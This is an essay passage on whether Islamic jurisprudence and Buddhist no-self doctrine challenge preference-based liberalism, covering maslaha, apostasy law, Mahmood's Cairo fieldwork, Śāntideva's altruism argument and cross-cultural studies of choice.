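Jurists often have to decide cases that neither the Qur'an nor the reports about Muhammad, called hadith, mention. Many of them appeal to *maslaha*, the common good or public interest. In his book on legal theory, *al-Mustasfa*, al-Ghazali notes that the word ordinarily means obtaining benefits and avoiding harms. He sets this meaning aside because it refers to people's own purposes, whereas he wants to know what the law is for. His answer is that it protects five interests, which he illustrates with existing rules:

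- religion, protected by punishing people who lead others into unbelief or heresy
- life, protected by retaliation for murder
- intellect, protected by the ban on wine
- lineage, protected by the ban on sex outside marriage
- property, protected by punishing thieves

As translated in Islam101's *Al-Ghazali on Sharia*, al-Ghazali calls everything that advances these interests a benefit and everything that fails to protect them corruption. By this standard, wine does not benefit a man even if he loves being drunk. This directly rejects preference sovereignty, the view that a person's own preferences determine what is good for him.

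Al-Ghazali also ranked interests by urgency, and al-Shatibi built a general theory of the law on this ranking. Necessities are the five interests, without which life falls into disorder. Needs are things that spare people hardship, such as permission for a traveller to postpone a fast. Refinements, such as cleanliness and good manners, make life more decent. A lower-ranked interest gives way when upholding it would defeat a higher one, so a starving person may eat pork.

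Early Muslim authorities faced a problem with craftsmen that shows how the method works. Normally, someone looking after another person's goods did not have to pay if they disappeared through no fault of his. Suppose a tailor says that thieves took a customer's cloth. A jurist could reason as follows:

1. No text settles whether tailors must pay for lost cloth.
2. The customer's property is at stake, and so is the tailor's.
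3. People would suffer real hardship without tailors. But if any tailor could escape payment by reporting a theft, customers would lose their cloth or stop hiring tailors.
4. No text forbids making tailors pay, so the tailor must replace the cloth unless he can prove that he was not at fault.

A liberal might reach the same rule by asking what tailors and customers would agree to, but the jurist does not need even their hypothetical agreement. In *Al-Ghazali's Theory of Munasaba*, Qomariyah describes a closely related technique, in which a jurist decides a new case from the meaning behind the law, without direct support in a text. For example, if wine is banned to protect the intellect, he can extend the ban to a drug unknown in Muhammad's time.

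Al-Ghazali was wary of jurists who appealed to the common good too freely. In one case, a king had broken his Ramadan fast by sleeping with a woman. He was supposed to free a slave, and to fast for two months only if he could not. One scholar ordered him to fast anyway, since a king would hardly notice the loss of a slave. Al-Ghazali rejected this ruling because it contradicted the text. He also held that passengers on a sinking boat may not throw one person overboard to save the rest. But he would let archers shoot at an army hiding behind Muslim captives if the army would otherwise certainly conquer the Muslims and kill them all.

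These limits give individuals some protection, though rulers have not always observed them. Jackson (2026), in *The Islamic Secular and the End of History*, recounts that the caliph Umar banished Nasr ibn al-Hajjaj from Medina because his good looks tempted the women, though Nasr had done nothing wrong. The nineteenth-century jurist Ibn Abidin approved of this as policy, while admitting that the jurists' own rules do not permit banishing a man for his looks.

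The interests al-Ghazali lists look a little like Rawls's primary goods, since almost everyone has a use for life, a working mind and some property. But the list openly includes religion, by which he meant Islam. Modern jurists have extended it, and in the 1940s the Tunisian scholar Muhammad al-Tahir ibn Ashur counted freedom and equality among the aims of the law. The method can therefore support personal freedom, but a jurist who uses it protects freedom because it serves the law's purposes, and has to weigh it against the law's other aims.

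### Correcting other people

The Qur'an praises people who command right and forbid wrong. According to a well-known hadith, a Muslim who sees something wrong should change it with his hand, or if he cannot, with his tongue, or if he cannot do that, with his heart. This duty makes a neighbour's conduct partly one's own concern. Michael Cook's *Commanding Right and Forbidding Wrong in Islamic Thought* (2000), the standard history, begins with a woman who was attacked at a Chicago train station in 1988 while bystanders did almost nothing. Most liberals would agree that the bystanders should have helped her, but Muslim jurists also applied the duty to wrongs without a victim, such as drinking.

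Al-Ghazali discussed the duty to command right and forbid wrong at length and set limits on it. He held that one may not spy on people or break into a house to find out what they are doing, though one may act on loud drunkenness that passers-by can hear. He retold a story in which Umar climbed a wall and caught a man sinning at home. The man replied that he had disobeyed God once, but Umar had done so three times, by spying, by not using the door and by entering without a greeting. Umar left him alone after he promised to repent.

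This gives people some privacy, but it depends on whether others can see what they do, whereas the liberal boundary depends on whether they harm others or only themselves. Governments have also turned the duty into a job for officials. Saudi Arabia's religious police could arrest people until 2016, and in 2024 the Taliban gave inspectors in Afghanistan power to enforce rules on beards, music and women's clothing. A salaried inspector who can have people jailed has far more power than a neighbour who speaks up, and the old rule against spying is hard to enforce against him.

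Someone who accepts free passage away from a neighbour who drinks has not discharged her duty to forbid wrong. On an island where no one drinks, she no longer has to watch him, but she has done nothing to change his behaviour. UniGov would let her argue with him but not take his bottle, so she could oppose his drinking through speech and inward disapproval, but not through physical action.

### Secular law and religious duties

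The anthropologist Talal Asad questioned whether liberal states leave people alone. In *Formations of the Secular* (2003), he argued that secularism does more than remove religion from public life. A secular state has to decide what religion is, and its laws and schools encourage the kind of person who owns herself and treats her beliefs as private opinions.

In later work, Asad gave the example of France's 2004 ban on conspicuous religious signs, including headscarves, in state schools. He pointed out that a girl who wears a headscarf as a duty may not intend it as a sign of anything. For her it is part of how she lives. To call it a sign, officials had to replace her account of religion with their own.

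Asad gives liberals good reason to admit that liberal societies shape people too. He does not show that the results are bad, or that people brought up in a liberal society cannot judge it. Religious schools also form the people who later defend them, so his argument gives a believer no more reason to trust her own upbringing than anyone else's. The French ban is also a poor example of respect for individual choice, and many liberals opposed it because it overrode the girls' choices.

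### Learning to be shy in Cairo

A stronger challenge to autonomy comes from people who work hard to become obedient. In *Feminist Theory, Agency, and the Liberatory Subject*, the anthropologist Saba Mahmood (2006) reports on two years of fieldwork (1995 to 1997) among women who taught one another about Islam in five Cairo mosques. Between 10 and 500 women attended each lesson. They had entered a field that learned men had long controlled, but many of the virtues they sought, such as modesty and humility, kept women subordinate.

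One of them, Amal, was confident and outspoken. She had thought it would be hypocritical to act shy without feeling it. Then she read a verse in the Qur'an about a woman who walks shyly towards Moses, and she decided she could create the feeling by acting shy. Her friend Nama compared this to wearing the veil. At first a woman feels embarrassed and worries that she will never find a husband, but she wears it because God commands it, and eventually she feels uncomfortable without it.

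Mahmood traces this idea to Aristotle, who thought that people become brave by doing brave things. Al-Ghazali adapted it, and popular booklets in Cairo still recommended his exercises. Feminist scholars had often looked for women's agency in acts of resistance, including unconscious ones. Mahmood argues that people also exercise agency in "the multiple ways in which one *inhabits* norms". For example, a pianist who practises scales for years is exercising agency, even though she did not invent the scales.

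Mahmood's argument is persuasive about agency, but it is less damaging to the case for autonomy than it first appears. Autonomy is the capacity to direct one's life by ends one has examined and accepts, and Amal examined hers carefully. None of the four women Mahmood describes most closely came from a devout family, and some had fought their relatives to become devout. Kymlicka could count them as autonomous without much difficulty.

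He would have more trouble with Nama's explanation of why she wears the veil, because she puts God's command first and treats her acceptance as a response to it. For this reason, Mahmood is as critical of people who defend the veil as a woman's "free choice" as of those who condemn it outright. The defenders describe the decision accurately but leave out her reason for it.

Mahmood calls the four women "virtuosos of piety", but other Egyptians may have been much less consistent. The anthropologist Samuli Schielke studied young men in northern Egypt who prayed and fasted strictly during Ramadan, then went back to their old habits. In *Being Good in Ramadan* (2009), he argued that research on committed activists had made moral life look more coherent than it usually is.

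Training can also work on people who never asked for it. If repeated actions create feelings, a government that made every girl wear a veil might produce women who felt uncomfortable without one, and no one could tell from their discomfort whether they had ever wanted to be modest. Mahmood does not defend such laws. She writes that explaining a tradition does not justify it and that she is not asking anyone to stop criticising patriarchy. She asks whether feminists understand the lives they want to change, and whether they may themselves change as they find out.

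### The modern state and the jurists' law

Before the nineteenth century, Muslim rulers issued orders and collected taxes, but independent jurists developed most of the sharia. In *The Impossible State* (2013), the legal historian Wael Hallaq argues that no modern state can adopt this law without losing the law's moral character. A modern state claims to be the source of all law within its borders. It writes the law into codes, administers it through officials and educates people to be its citizens. Hallaq concludes that an "Islamic state" is a contradiction in terms, and that the modern state shapes people into citizens who cannot fully live as Muslims.

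MacIntyre had a similar complaint about states that try to teach virtue. If Hallaq is right that turning sharia into state law damages it, Muslims would have a religious reason to refuse a state's offer to enforce it. But Hallaq's argument is about institutions, and it does not show that a Muslim who values her own freedom has misunderstood her religion, since she could accept his view of the state and still want to leave her village.

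Ahmad, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Does The Legacy of Colonialism Define Islamism?*, reply that Hallaq leaves too little room for Muslims who have adapted older ideas, such as consultation and the public interest, to parliaments and constitutions. They also report scholars' concern that he idealises premodern government, which had its own hierarchies and exclusions. They analyse his wording and find that it makes failure look inevitable. This is useful evidence about his rhetoric, but only successful institutions could show that he is wrong, and the paper does not assess whether his critique of the state is convincing. Irfan Ahmad (2015), in *On the State of the (Im)possible*, suggests separating the call for an Islamic state from faith in the state itself, which would leave room for other kinds of Islamic politics.

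Jackson thinks Muslims may accept or reject the modern state. He argues that premodern jurists limited what sharia could decide. Sharia obliges a man to support his family, for example, but does not determine what training he should get or which job will pay enough. Al-Khwarizmi opens his ninth-century book on algebra by praising God but never cites the Qur'an to prove a formula. Jackson calls such matters, including traffic laws, pollution and space exploration, both secular and Islamic. He thinks Muslims and non-Muslims can discuss them on equal terms.

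For matters that religious law does settle, Jackson prefers legal pluralism, in which communities in the same country follow different laws. He gives India, Israel, Ghana and Greece as modern states that keep elements of this system. It resembles Archipelago, except that the communities share a country instead of living on separate islands, which exposes a problem about exit that the separation had hidden.

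Egypt's Coptic Church wants to keep refusing remarriage to people who divorced for reasons it does not recognise. The legal scholar Mohammad Fadel asks why individual Christians would agree to this when most of their Muslim neighbours face no such restriction. Jackson answers that Fadel assumes Coptic faith counts for very little. But Fadel is asking about Copts who do not agree. If the state let Copts remarry, devout Copts could still follow their church's rule. As things stand, a Copt who no longer believes in the rule cannot escape it without leaving the church. Jackson is right that the church would lose some authority if the state stopped recognising its rules, though it would still decide whom to marry in its own ceremonies.

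### Arguments for freedom of conscience

Several Muslim thinkers defend individual rights while holding that duties come from God. They often cite Qur'an 2:256, "There is no compulsion in religion". According to an early report, before Islam some women in Medina had vowed to raise a child as a Jew if it survived. When Muhammad expelled a Jewish tribe, some of these children were living with it, and their families wanted to keep them and make them Muslims. The verse forbade this, and the children could choose whether to leave with the tribe.

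Some classical scholars thought later verses about fighting had replaced this verse. Others thought it protected Jews and Christians under Muslim rule from forced conversion, but not Muslims who wanted to leave Islam. Quoting the verse therefore doesn't settle the matter, and its modern defenders give further reasons.

Abdullahi An-Na'im, a Sudanese-born legal scholar, argues in *Islam and the Secular State* (2008) that faith and religious practice have value only when they are sincere, so fasting out of fear of the police has no religious worth. He adds that when a parliament enacts a rule from sharia, it enacts the winning side's interpretation, and the result is ordinary state law. He therefore wants a state that is neutral towards religion, partly so that he can be a Muslim by conviction. Believers could still argue for laws on religious grounds, provided they also offered reasons that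 other citizens could accept or reject without sharing the religion.

Khaled Abou El Fadl, an Islamic jurist at UCLA, argues in *Islam and the Challenge of Democracy* (2004) that God's law is perfect but nobody's understanding of it is, so a ruler who claims to enforce God's will is claiming a status that belongs to God. He thinks constitutional democracy, with firm individual rights, is the best protection against such rulers. Jackson similarly worries about confusing a government's policies with sharia. He asks whether marrying at 17 becomes a sin if a state sets the minimum age at 18.

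In *The Islamic Roots of Democratic Pluralism* (2001), Abdulaziz Sachedina relies on the Qur'anic idea that God gives every human being an innate moral sense. People of different faiths can therefore cooperate on justice, while each person answers to God alone for their beliefs. In his view, governments may regulate how people treat one another but not their relationship with God. This line is hard to draw, because a jurist like al-Ghazali could say that preaching heresy affects other people too.

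All three arguments reach a liberal conclusion without treating the individual's will as the source of obligation. On these views, the state should let a person sincerely reject Islam even though she may be making a terrible mistake.

### Loyalty to a liberal state

In *Islamic doctrines of citizenship in liberal democracies* (2006), the political theorist Andrew March examined whether Muslims can accept citizenship in a non-Muslim democracy for Islamic reasons. He looked for Islamic arguments that could contribute to the "overlapping consensus" Rawls had hoped for, in which people with different beliefs support the same political principles, each for reasons based on their own beliefs.

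March found strong arguments for living in a non-Muslim state, being loyal to it, treating non-Muslims as political equals and contributing to their welfare. Medieval jurists, for instance, held that a Muslim who enters a non-Muslim country under a promise of safety must honor the agreement and may not betray its people. He thinks such arguments also support Rawls's approach, since believers can more easily accept a liberalism that makes no claim to metaphysical truth.

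March's sources show what a Muslim could consistently believe, and he avoids saying how many do. An-Na'im's 2009 review of *Islam and Liberal Citizenship*, the book that grew out of this research, quotes March's description of the book's subject as "Islamic (as opposed to Muslim) attitudes". According to a review of *The Caliphate of Man*, March's later study of Islamist thinkers, the book describes a view of popular sovereignty in which human beings are God's deputies on earth. On that view, the people can rule themselves, but they hold their authority in trust.

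Loyalty is also easier to support than the freedom to change one's deepest beliefs. A man can pay taxes and vote in Canada, help his Christian neighbours, and still think his daughter has no right to leave Islam.

### Leaving Islam

The main Sunni and Shia schools of law traditionally prescribed death for a sane adult man who freely renounced Islam, usually after giving him time to repent. For a woman, Hanafi jurists instead prescribed imprisonment until she returned to the faith. An apostate's marriage also ended, and he could lose his property. The Qur'an threatens apostates with punishment after death but sets no penalty in this life, so jurists relied mainly on a hadith, "Whoever changes his religion, kill him".

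For people raised Muslim, the classical rule on apostasy is the hardest form of the exit problem. Most Muslims were born into Islam and, under that rule, could not decline it as adults, whereas a monk who breaks his vows made them himself. The penalty is also far heavier than the shunning or lost savings that other communities impose.

Reformers argue that the early Muslims punished apostates for treason. In Muhammad's time, a man who left Islam usually joined an enemy at war with the Muslims, and Hanafi jurists exempted women from execution on the grounds that women did not fight. The Iraqi-born jurist Taha Jabir al-Alwani claimed in *Apostasy in Islam* (2011) that Muhammad never had anyone killed merely for changing religion. Others think a single hadith is too weak a basis for an execution. The treason argument is plausible, and if it is right, the rule would not apply to someone who quietly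 loses her faith in peacetime. But most classical jurists outside the Hanafi school also applied the penalty to women, so evidently not all jurists thought the rule was about soldiers.

The Pew Research Center counted 22 countries with laws against apostasy in 2019. Some allow the death penalty, though executions for apostasy are rare. Sudan abolished its law in 2020. In a 2013 report, Pew found that 74% of Egyptian Muslims wanted sharia as the law of the land and that 86% of those favoured executing people who leave Islam, which comes to at least 64% of all Egyptian Muslims. In Kazakhstan, only 4% of those who wanted sharia favoured execution. Views differ too widely between countries to treat the classical rule that apostates should be executed as the belief of Muslims in general.

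Leaving Islam can also be difficult where no one threatens to kill those who leave. Lina Joy, a Malaysian who had become a Christian, wanted the word "Islam" removed from her identity card so that she could marry a Christian. In 2007 Malaysia's highest court ruled that she first needed a certificate from a sharia court. She could have moved abroad, but she wanted to stay in Malaysia and no longer be registered as a Muslim.

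People who say they are still Muslims have also been accused of apostasy. In 1985 Sudan hanged An-Na'im's teacher, the religious reformer Mahmoud Mohamed Taha, after he opposed the government's version of sharia. In 1995 an Egyptian court declared the scholar Nasr Hamid Abu Zayd an apostate because of how he studied the Qur'an, and it annulled his marriage. He insisted that he was a Muslim, and he and his wife moved to the Netherlands. If a tradition is a long argument among its members, as MacIntyre thought, apostasy verdicts let one side win by expelling the other.

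The reformers make a stronger case for letting a Muslim leave the faith than for letting a believer drink wine. Banning wine does not force anyone to believe anything, so the Quranic verse against compulsion in religion may not apply. An-Na'im's argument does apply, because he holds that sobriety enforced by the police has no religious value. A jurist who followed al-Ghazali could reply that enforced sobriety still protects the believer's mind.

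## Buddhist no-self and the authority of preferences

Most Buddhist philosophers think that no lasting person owns a preference. Designers of a choice-based future assume that each preference has such an owner, who forms it, acts on it and later lives with the result. Al-Ghazali also believed in a lasting person. He denied that a man's love of wine makes wine good for him, but he never doubted that the same man who drinks it will answer to God for it.

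### The monk and the chariot

The best-known explanation of no-self comes from *The Questions of King Milinda*, a dialogue between a Greek king of Bactria and a monk called Nāgasena. Pesala's *The Debate of King Milinda* dates it to about the first century BC. In the translation in Oklahoma State University's *What is a Chariot?*, Nāgasena tells the king that his name is only "a designation in common use" and that no permanent individual corresponds to it.

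Milinda asks who, in that case, wears the robes that people give to monks, who meditates and who commits crimes. If somebody killed Nāgasena, he says, it would not be murder, and Nāgasena's ordination must be void too. He then asks whether Nāgasena is his hair, his bones or his brain, or one of the five aggregates, the kinds of physical and mental events that Buddhists find in a person:

- physical form
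- sensations, such as pain
- perceptions, through which people recognise things
- dispositions, such as habits and intentions
- consciousness

Nāgasena answers that he is none of these, nor all of them combined, nor anything apart from them. Milinda concludes that the name is an empty sound. Nāgasena then asks how the king travelled there, and Milinda says by chariot. But he has to admit that the chariot is not its pole, its axle or its wheels, nor something separate from them. He explains that people say "chariot" because those parts are present. Nāgasena replies that people use his name in the same way.

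Buddhists distinguish conventional truth from ultimate truth. It is conventionally true that Nāgasena met the king, because people have a useful practice of giving one name to a connected series of events. An ultimately true description would mention only things that exist regardless of what names people use. The Abhidharma philosophers, who systematised the Buddha's early teachings, thought such a description would list very brief physical and mental events and leave out persons. Philosophers of the later Madhyamaka school held that nothing exists ultimately and that things exist only conventionally.

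The convention is not arbitrary. Mark Siderits (2000), in *The Reality of Altruism*, considers a sneeze that relieves one person and startles another. Both feelings result from the sneeze, but only the relief belongs to the person who sneezed. Siderits argues that people group events to include as many as possible while keeping them closely connected. Once the startled listener walks away, what happens in her ear no longer affects the sneezer's nose.

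This also deals with Milinda's worry about murder. Killing and ordination happen to conventional persons, and that is the only kind of person a court or a monastery needs.

### What a younger self may decide

Suppose a woman of 25 joins a celibate colony whose charter forbids members to leave and requires them to be sterilised. She understands and accepts the terms. At 45 she wants to leave and have children. No one can apply preference sovereignty to her case without first deciding which of her preferences counts.

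People who would hold her to the charter usually say that she chose it herself at 25. A Buddhist can agree that this is conventionally true. Memories, habits and a slowly changing body connect the woman of 25 to the woman of 45, and people have good reasons to use one name for both. But the shared name doesn't explain why the younger woman's choice should bind the older one.

The older woman's preference does not automatically take priority either. She is also deciding for a woman of 70, who may wish she had stayed. If nobody owns the whole life, each preference needs some justification besides the fact that one of these women holds it.

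Siderits suggests that adults teach children to identify with their future selves because people who do so cause themselves less pain. A small child who hears "You'll be sorry tomorrow" does not yet care about the person who will be sorry. Binding commitments can have a similar justification. Nobody would lend money to people who could disown last year's promises, and parents need to rely on each other for longer than either can predict. A Buddhist can therefore ask the woman to keep many promises, but would want to know what good it does to enforce this one.

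The surgery calls for more caution than the charter. A colony can amend its rules when a member changes her mind, but nobody can consult the older woman before the operation. A long waiting period would at least let a slightly older woman reconsider.

The English philosopher Derek Parfit reached a similar view of persons in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He thought a person's identity over time consists of physical and psychological connections, some of which weaken over the years. In one example, a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates signs a document that gives the land to peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke it, and in middle age he asks. Parfit thought she might reasonably feel bound to the young man she had promised, almost as if he and her middle-aged husband were different people. Thinking of a life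 as a series of selves can therefore also strengthen an earlier self's claim.

The American philosopher Susan Wolf objected that Parfit's theory has no implications for how people should live. Harris (2018) thinks that her objection probably succeeds against Parfit but that Buddhists can answer it because they also make claims about impermanence and suffering.

### Wanting what keeps one unhappy

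The Buddha taught that craving causes suffering and that ignorance sustains craving. Someone has a pleasant sensation, wants it to continue and clings to whatever produced it. When the sensation fades, as it must, she is hurt and looks for more. Satisfying the craving brings relief but also strengthens the habit. A person who believed in an immortal soul could accept all of this, so this account challenges preference sovereignty even if Nāgasena was wrong about the self.

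On this view, a preference can be mistaken even when the person has all the ordinary facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śāntideva* describes how the Indian monk, who lived around the early eighth century, applied this idea to anger. He argued that people who harm us act from causes they do not control, and quoted a comparison with trees that rub together in the wind and start a fire without meaning to. Suppose an islander wants his rude neighbour expelled. An official who counts preferences will include this one, but Śāntideva thought such a wish rested on an error and would fade if the islander saw his neighbour clearly.

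According to *Candrakīrti on the Use and Misuse of the Chariot Argument*, the Madhyamaka philosopher Candrakīrti mocked the idea that people would stop identifying with an "I" once they gave up belief in a permanent self. Most people who want a second helping of food, for example, are not thinking about a permanent self. Because argument alone is not enough to see clearly, Buddhists train their attention through meditation so that they can notice a desire before they act on it.

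Peter Hershock (2025), in *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, argues that digital platforms make this harder. The platforms hold people's attention, record what people respond to and offer more of it, which reinforces their cravings. In *Consciousness, Attention, and Intelligent Technology*, published by Buddhistdoor Global, Hershock grants that such technology gives people far more freedom of choice. But he thinks they may lose the freedom to direct their attention, and then the freedom to form their own intentions, without which "the line between choice and compulsion dissolves".

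The American students who would have paid to get their whole campus off TikTok knew that something was wrong, but Hershock's argument also applies to a contented user who would pay nothing to be rid of it. He does not measure how far platforms change what people want, and "dissolves" seems too strong, since someone who checks her phone too often can still choose sensibly between two jobs. He is right, however, that having more options does not help much if whoever provides them also shapes what people want.

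Liberals who value autonomy can agree, because they want people to live by ends they have examined. But the Buddhist standard is far harder to meet. If nearly everyone wrongly believes in a lasting self, nearly every preference is defective to some degree, and an official who discounted defective preferences could ignore almost anyone. But the official has cravings too, perhaps for power. He cannot remove other people's cravings by decree, since the Buddha says in the *Dhammapada*, an early collection of his sayings, that no one can purify another. The official would do better to ensure that people have some quiet and can find a teacher.

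### Suffering without an owner

Śāntideva also used no-self to argue that people should care about everyone's suffering equally. The argument appears in the eighth chapter of his *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a guide for bodhisattvas, who vow to become Buddhas in order to free all beings from suffering. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Other people's suffering is like mine, and none of us wants it.
2. An egoist says that he guards only against suffering that hurts him. But tomorrow's pain does not hurt him today, and he guards against that.
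3. He may answer that he is the one who will feel it tomorrow. But a person is a series of events, and a series is no more real than a queue or an army.
4. Ultimately, then, suffering has no owner, so ownership cannot be a reason to prevent some of it and ignore the rest.
5. Everyone agrees that suffering should be prevented. Therefore all of it should be.

The scholar Paul Williams argued in *Altruism and Reality* (1998) that Śāntideva had destroyed the bodhisattva path. *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?* (Harris 2011) sets out Williams's reasoning. If persons exist conventionally, I can tell myself apart from another person, and "I can still be selfish". To rule this out, Śāntideva would have to deny that persons exist even conventionally, but then there would be no bodhisattva and nobody to help. Williams also thought that the idea of a pain that nobody feels makes no sense.

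Siderits replies that Śāntideva can still accept that persons exist conventionally, and that a bodhisattva needs this convention to know who is in pain. He argues that the convention of caring especially about one's own future exists to reduce suffering, and that people could reduce it further by caring about others as well. On his view, the training that taught a child to care about tomorrow was good but incomplete. He accepts that pains have no owner at the ultimate level, but denies that they occur without being felt.

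Priest, Garfield and Jenkins (2014), in *The Śāntideva Passage*, agree that persons can be real without being ultimately real. As a follower of Madhyamaka, Śāntideva thought that suffering was also only conventionally real, so if people could disregard whatever is only conventionally real, they could disregard suffering too. The paper describes two other readings of the verses. One treats them as a meditation exercise that changes how people see one another. The other, which the paper attributes to a fifteenth-century Tibetan commentary, drops the claim that persons are unreal and challenges the egoist to say what makes him special.

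That is a good challenge, but Priest and colleagues point out that the argument starts from the premise that suffering is bad whoever has it. An egoist who accepts this premise has already conceded nearly the whole argument. They also note that he can say what is special about his future self, since that self, rather than Archibald, will have the hangover if he drinks too much tonight.

Harris thinks Śāntideva faces a dilemma. If the connection between today's drinker and tomorrow's sufferer matters, the egoist has a reason to put himself first. If it does not, he may ask why he should care about tomorrow's suffering at all. Harris suggests that people agree on preventing suffering partly because they believe that they and those they love will still be there to suffer. Siderits can answer only by relying on the claim that suffering is bad, which no-self does not establish. Śāntideva therefore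 does not prove that everyone must be impartial, but he weakens the egoist's claim that "because it is mine" needs no further defence.

### Rights for conventional persons

A government that took the idea of ownerless suffering literally could be dangerous. Suppose 100 people join the celibate colony, and a rule against leaving spares each member who remains content 5 units of distress but causes 30 units for each member who comes to regret joining. If 14 regret it, the rule prevents 86 × 5 = 430 units and causes 14 × 30 = 420. Someone who cares only about the total will keep the 14 inside. Rawls objected that utilitarians, who judge actions by total happiness, do not take seriously the distinction between persons, but Śāntideva denies that this distinction is ultimately real.

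Śāntideva wrote that a bodhisattva should cause a small pain to prevent a great one, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he never explicitly discusses harming one person to spare another. His examples concern what a bodhisattva should give up herself, including her life. Imposing a sacrifice on 14 unwilling people is very different, although nothing in the five steps forbids it.

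Conventional persons therefore have good reason to want rights, and some Buddhists have asked whether such persons can have them. In *Are There "Human Rights" in Buddhism?* (1995), Damien Keown observes that neither Sanskrit nor Pali has a word for a right that belongs to an individual. But Buddhist teachings include mutual duties, and Keown reasons that if a husband has a duty to support his wife, she is entitled to his support. He calls this a concept of rights in embryo, and concedes that Buddhists lagged far behind Christians and Muslims in social thought.

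Such an entitlement is still weaker than a modern right, because the wife may have no power to demand what her husband owes her. Schmidt-Leukel reports a similar difference between Perera and Junger. Both think Buddhists can accept what declarations of human rights contain, but Junger doubts that the concept of human rights helps anyone follow the Buddha's teaching.

A simpler objection is that a right needs an owner, and the doctrine of no-self leaves no one to own it. May (1998), in *Buddhism and Human Rights*, similarly classes human rights among man-made concepts, with which Buddhist philosophy is not deeply concerned. But monks and ordinations are conventional too, and Buddhists have made careful rules about both for over two thousand years. If Nāgasena, who is a person only by convention, can own a robe, he can also have a right not to have it taken.

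Keown also suggests that no-self makes all individuals equal, which could support natural rights. But equality alone does not establish rights, since people could all be equal in having none. The European Academy of Religion and Society's *Can human rights be justified in Buddhist ethics?* gives a better argument: human beings can cultivate their minds and become enlightened, and they need freedom of conscience, speech and association to do so.

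Buddhist monasteries have demanding rules, but monks may leave. A monk chooses to be ordained, and under the traditional code he can leave by telling someone who understands him that he is giving up the training. In Thailand many men ordain for only a few weeks or months. The code is stricter for nuns, who cannot be ordained again if they leave. It also requires candidates to have their parents' permission, so it does not treat joining as a purely individual decision. Monasteries have lasted in several countries without binding monks for life, which is some evidence that a demanding community can survive when its members are free to leave.

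The bodhisattva's vow is harder to give up, and Śāntideva hoped to keep his for as long as the world lasts. He was committing later stages of the series to an enormous task, even beyond his own death. Their reason to carry it out would be the same as his, that beings were still suffering. He could not consistently say that they must do it because he had chosen it.

No-self removes the separate individual from whom liberals begin, but the reasoning behind it also applies to communities, so communitarians cannot easily use it against liberals. Śāntideva's example of an unreal collection is an army, and a Buddhist can analyse a nation into its parts just as Nāgasena analysed the chariot. Confucians who define a person by her relationships still start from father and daughter, whereas a Buddhist would analyse both of them and the family too. Communities can matter conventionally, as persons do,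 but by Siderits's test they are much looser collections, and a nation has no sensations apart from those of its people.

Japanese Zen teachers nevertheless invoked no-self to encourage soldiers to die for the emperor, as the historian Brian Victoria showed in *Zen at War* (1997). A recruit could have answered that the empire had no self either. His fear and the fear of the people he was supposed to kill were both reasons to keep him out of the battle.

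## Evidence on how cultures value individual choice

Neither Śāntideva's verses nor al-Ghazali's rulings show how much people in Lhasa or Cairo care today about choosing for themselves. Lee Kuan Yew claimed to know what Asians preferred, but his dispute with his critics turned more on history than on data. Psychologists and pollsters have since collected plenty of data, and much of the disagreement about it comes from running four questions together:

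- Do people think of the things they do as choices?
- Does choosing a task make them keener to do it?
- Are people who feel free happier?
- Do people approve of individual choice, for themselves and for others?

People who don't see their everyday actions as choices may still be unhappy when others make important decisions for them. For example, a man may never think of his lunch as a choice and still be miserable in a job his uncle picked for him.

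### What people call a choice

Americans are more likely than Indians to describe what they do as choosing, according to five studies in *What Counts as a Choice?* (Savani, Markus and colleagues, 2010). Krishna Savani's dissertation, *Cultural variation in choice and its consequences* (2010), describes the experiments. Americans reported making more choices during the day than Indians reported. When an experimenter subtly led people through the same series of actions, Americans more often called those actions choices. They also saw more choices in a video of an actor spending time in his apartment.

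In another experiment, 90 Americans and 128 Indians recalled either personal actions or responses to other people, and said whether each was a choice. The Indians saw fewer choices overall than the Americans did, but they were more likely to see a choice in their responses to others than in their personal actions. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this experiment in *Many Labs 2*, a project that retested 28 psychological findings in dozens of countries.

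| Share of actions people called choices | Personal actions | Actions involving others |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, original study | 83% | 82% |
| Indians, original study | 61% | 71% |
| Indians, replication (122 people) | 63% | 63% |
| All university samples, replication (3,506 people) | 74% | 82% |

Indians in the replication did not distinguish between the two kinds of action, although the sample as a whole did. The pattern that the original study found only among Indians therefore appeared almost everywhere else. Klein and colleagues did not test whether Indians see fewer choices than Americans, though the low Indian figures fit that claim.

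Other replication attempts have had mixed results. FORRT's *What Counts as a Choice?*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a student project that failed and a larger study that repeated the video experiment with over 400 people and got almost the same averages as the original. It also lists a reanalysis of the original data that tested five of the claims and could reproduce only two. The general difference between Americans and Indians is probably real, but the evidence for the details is weak.

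Savani and his co-authors suggested that the benefits of giving people as much choice as possible may be limited to North America. Their experiments cannot show this, because they measured what people call a choice, not how having a choice affects them. A woman who thinks of her marriage as something that happened to her, for example, may still be much better off because nobody forced her into it. Rosemont's appeal to the missing words in classical Chinese has the same weakness.

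A related finding matters more to designers because it limits what they can infer from people's choices. *Let your preference be your guide* (Savani, Markus and Conner, 2008) reports six studies in which North Americans' choices followed their personal preferences more closely than middle-class Indians' choices did. If a student in Delhi buys the shoes her mother would approve of, a shopkeeper learns less about her taste than he would from a student in Chicago who buys the pair she likes best. UniGov's clerk, who infers what people want from where they live, would be wrong more often on some islands than on others.

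Choosing can also change what people like. *What Drives Whom?* (Hernandez and Iyengar 2001) describes an experiment by Steven Heine and Darrin Lehman in which people chose between two CDs they found equally attractive. North Americans afterwards liked the chosen CD more and the rejected one less, while Japanese participants showed no comparable shift. Etsuko Hoshino-Browne and her colleagues later found that Asian Canadians did show such a shift after choosing for a close friend. A settler who grows fonder of her island after moving there may therefore be reacting partly to having chosen it.

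### Mothers, teachers and strangers

In a meta-analysis of 41 studies, Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008) found that having a choice increased people's intrinsic motivation, meaning their motivation to do something for its own sake. The effect was stronger for children than for adults.

*Rethinking the Value of Choice* (Iyengar and Lepper, 1999) is the best-known challenge to this result. In its first study, about a hundred children aged seven to nine in San Francisco, some Anglo American and others from Chinese or Japanese families, worked on anagrams. A third picked one of six sets of anagrams, an experimenter picked for another third, and the rest were told that their mothers had picked.

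Anglo American children did far better with anagrams they had picked themselves. Asian American children did best with anagrams they believed their mothers had picked and worst with those the experimenter had picked. Iyengar later wrote in *The Art of Choosing* (2010) that Asian American children who believed their mothers had picked solved about 30% more than those who chose for themselves.

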